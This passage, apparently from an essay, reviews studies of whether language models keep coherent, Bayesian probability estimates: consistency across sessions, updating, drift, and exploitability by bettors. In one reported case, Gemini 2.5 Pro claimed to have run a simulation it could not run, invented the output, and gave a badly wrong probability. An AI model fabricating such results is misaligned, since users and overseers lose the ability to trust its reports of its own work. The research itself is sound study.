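| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 1,000 or more people by the end of 2026 | 3% | The death toll from the same fighting reaches four figures | 10% |

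Across separate sessions, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the sets for almost every type of question. Within a single conversation, Gemini did so in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one of the 30.

The first figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy as a violation, however small, and used a setting that makes answers partly random, so a model could fail just by giving slightly different answers to the same question. They also paired a question about whether courts will "block" a rule with one about whether courts will "strike down" the same rule, though courts can block a rule without striking it down. But it is hard to explain away a model's answer that Russia was 20 percentage points more likely to hold 75% of a region than 70% of it.

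The second figure may overstate the models' coherence, because in a shared conversation a model can see its first answer and subtract it from 100%. Asked in separate sessions, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. If Gemini kept to its first answer within a shared conversation, it would put the chance of a blockade or quarantine at 35% when asked about that first, and at 12% when asked the reverse first. Each conversation would be coherent, but a bettor could buy a $1 bet on the event for 12 cents in one and sell it for 35 cents in the other. A model can therefore make two answers add up to 100% without having a stable estimate of the risk to Taiwan. Filbry and colleagues similarly attribute the failures to the lack of anything that persists between sessions, not to ignorance of the rules.

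### Updating and model size

A test of updating must measure each model at least twice, before and after the evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took these measurements from token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the next pieces of text.

In one of their examples, a speaker who has been discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the model gives some probability to "Jane Austen" and some to "William Shakespeare". The test then inserts the remark "I prefer reading social observers" and reads the two probabilities again. Bayes' theorem says that

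new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the remark is from a fan of Austen than from a fan of Shakespeare. The model's own probabilities supply this number too. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 2 on Austen and finds the remark four times likelier from one of her fans. The odds should then become 2 to 1.

Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithm of the expected change in the odds and the logarithm of the actual change. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count. None of these models was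 recent or large even in July 2025, and none had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The coefficient measures how closely a model's changes correlate with the correct ones, but not whether they are large enough. In the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, the changes were too small, typically 30% to 48% of the expected size on the logarithmic scale. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should on that scale would still score a perfect 1. If it started with the same credences as our agent with the barometer, it would raise its credence in rain from 0.6 to about 0.71 after the barometer fell, instead of to 0.8, and Lewis's bettor could take 4.5 cents from it for each dollar bet on rain.

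It is also unclear whose belief this is, because the model is predicting which favourite author an imaginary speaker will name, and it gains or loses nothing by its answer. Imran and colleagues accept that token probabilities may be a poor guide to any belief a model would act on.

*BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and Samanta, 2026) found the same trend in conversations where evidence arrives over several turns. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer.

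### Long games

We can't infer from the trend with size whether a model keeps updating well as a conversation goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model plays many rounds against an opponent of one of two types. The types favour different moves, so each of the opponent's moves is evidence of its type.

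Sobotka and colleagues measured each model's beliefs by asking it in words and by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's type from the model's internal activity. They applied Imran and colleagues' coefficient to both the stated and the internal beliefs. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much better than the stated ones. But the coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10, and in poker and a word game about finding an impostor, it did so by the third turn. In the simplest game, Llama's internal updates began at about the right size and became too small.

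How much a bettor could make from this depends on how sure the model already is. Suppose a certain move is twice as likely from the first type of opponent. A Bayesian who sees it goes from 0.50 to 0.67, or from 0.98 to 0.99. These changes are equal in log-odds, so the coefficient treats missing either one as equally bad, although the first error misprices a $1 bet by 17 cents and the second by 1 cent. If the models had mostly worked out the opponent's type by round 10, a bettor could have made little from the decline. This is less plausible for the poker games, because three turns of betting can hardly reveal which of 20 cards an opponent holds.

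The same experiments give reason to be cautious about stated credences. The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four out of five comparisons, so a model can fail to report information it has. The models also used this information poorly. In about 95% of the simple games, the best reply to the model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. If a model sets prices the way it plays games, neither its stated beliefs nor its internal ones will reliably predict what it charges.

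### The martingale test

Another way to test updating is to look for predictable changes of mind. A Bayesian expects their future credence to equal their present credence on average, much as Reflection requires. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Our agent with the barometer has credence 0.6 in rain now and expects to move to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages 0.6. If the average were 0.7, the agent would expect to become more confident of rain, and should already be more confident.

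Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models of the time updated like Bayesians. They had the models continue a series of data, such as coin tosses, and checked whether their predictions drifted as the series grew. A Bayesian learns nothing on average from data it generates itself, so its predictions should not drift on average. The models' predictions did drift, and Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

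Kim and colleagues returned to the question in June 2026, testing Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on multiple-choice questions. This format let them read exact token probabilities, where Falck and colleagues had relied on samples. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its early drift soon faded, but Llama settled on worse answers. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% of the time when judged by its long run of answers. Its accuracy returned to 78% when it was first shown five of its own independent answers. Some of the drift may therefore come from the odd instruction to keep answering the same question.

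Kim and colleagues also stress that passing the test isn't enough to make a model Bayesian. An agent that kept its credence in rain at 0.6 whatever the barometer read would pass, because its credence never changes, but Lewis's bettor could still take 10 cents from it.

### Stubborn or jumpy

A statistical version of the test compares a model's starting belief with its later change in belief over many questions. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) use the slope of the line that best predicts the change from the starting belief. A slope of zero means that the starting belief does not help predict the change. A positive slope means that the model's beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which they call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step of reasoning, on average, than one that starts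 at 0.2.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and four other models of that generation on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. They had a second model read the first one's reasoning and judge how confident it sounded, rather than using stated probabilities or token probabilities. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions, and set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to give less accurate forecasts.

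Newer models failed in the opposite direction, by overreacting to new results. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to find the best recipe for a chemical or a protein by choosing a few experiments at a time and seeing the results. A second model again estimated the tested model's beliefs from its reasoning. All five overreacted even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated words such as makes of car and kinds of tree. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

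The two findings are compatible. He et al. mostly studied models reasoning without new information, while Akke et al. gave them a stream of data. A model could stick too closely to its initial view when reasoning alone and still overreact to new data.

Errors in measuring beliefs can affect both studies. If a model's credence stays at 0.6 but the judge reads it as 0.7, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have backed away from its earlier view. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings and got a slope of −0.035, which looks like overreaction. They derived a correction that brings this slope close to zero, but the real models still overreacted after it was applied. This kind of noise lowers the slope, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

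A more basic difficulty is that a Bayesian expects no drift according to its *own* credences, whereas these studies average over actual outcomes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in each of 100 claims, of which only 60 are true. When it looks them up, it correctly moves each credence to 1 or 0, and its average falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If it also has credence 0.1 in another 100 claims, of which 40 are true, its average for those rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The slope of the change in credence against initial credence is then −0.75, which would count as extreme overreaction on this test, although the agent's only fault was its initial overconfidence.

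Some of what Akke and colleagues found could therefore be due to models starting out too confident, and some of what He and colleagues found could be due to models starting out not confident enough. Falck and colleagues' version of the test avoids this problem because the model generates the data from its own predictions.

### Working out the right answer

In the second half of their study, Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models get the right answer when given everything they need for a Bayesian calculation. They invented families of proteins, so that no model could have read about them, and put the starting probabilities and the formulas for each protein's properties in the prompt. In one example with four proteins, a single measurement practically rules out two of them.

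| | Xylocorein | Nebulase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability after the measurement | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 4 without reasoning | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, all five models in the main test did badly, including those from 2026. When they also had to choose which measurements to make, the final probability they gave to the right protein was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning on, the newer models came close to the exact answer on problems like the one above, and their mistakes were mostly in arithmetic.

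A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one. In one example, it described running the simulation anyway, made up the output, and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 27%.

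They also had models play Twenty Questions, and compared each model's beliefs about the hidden animal with those implied by its own judgements of the individual answers. Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it could reason. They read token probabilities from the models without reasoning but asked the reasoning models to state their probabilities, so the results with and without reasoning are less directly comparable.

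These results show that recent models can conditionalize when given a prior and the likelihoods. They don't show that Gemini would revise its opinion about Taiwan in the same way, since there it has to supply both itself and may supply different ones next time. But an owner worried about being exploited could store one set of probabilities outside the model and give it to every session. Filbry and colleagues recommend something similar for consistency across conversations.

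### Accuracy or exploitation

Coherence seems to improve with capability, both in models trained only to predict text and in finished assistants, and the ability to reason improves it further. The trend is uneven, though. In the largest of these tests, an open-weight model from 2025 scored higher than the newer models. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and they were tested only for coherence at a single point in time. There seem to be no published results for their successors.

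Pressure to avoid exploitation would make better-trained models more coherent, but so would pressure to be accurate, so the trend alone doesn't establish its cause. We can rule out pressure to avoid exploitation for the models that Imran and colleagues tested, because those models had only learned to predict text and nobody had traded with them. For the other models, the correlation between coherence and accuracy is consistent with pressure to be accurate, but skill at arithmetic or at reading questions carefully could explain both.

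The remaining errors can be exploitable even when they barely affect accuracy. Forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, for example, would become coherent if each moved by 0.011, which would improve the Brier score by about 0.0001 per forecast. The Brier scores of the most and least accurate models in that test differed by 0.019, so training for accuracy would barely reward the correction. A bettor would make 3.3 cents from the same error with $1 bets and $3,300 with $100,000 bets.

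A bettor chooses how to word a request, so if mentioning a phone battery moved the model's price, the bettor would quickly learn to mention one. Training against competent traders should remove such errors early. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, still makes them. This is roughly what we should expect if training rewarded these models for accuracy and put them under little or no pressure from exploitation.

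Developers have probably never trained a frontier model against traders who exploit its incoherence, so the test results don't show that this pressure would fail to make one coherent. Someone could test this by training two copies of a frontier model to the same accuracy, one of them against traders, as Dragonevskiy did with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One could also check whether models that trade with strangers for real money become more coherent over successive versions than equally accurate models that don't. Neither comparison seems to have been published for a frontier model.
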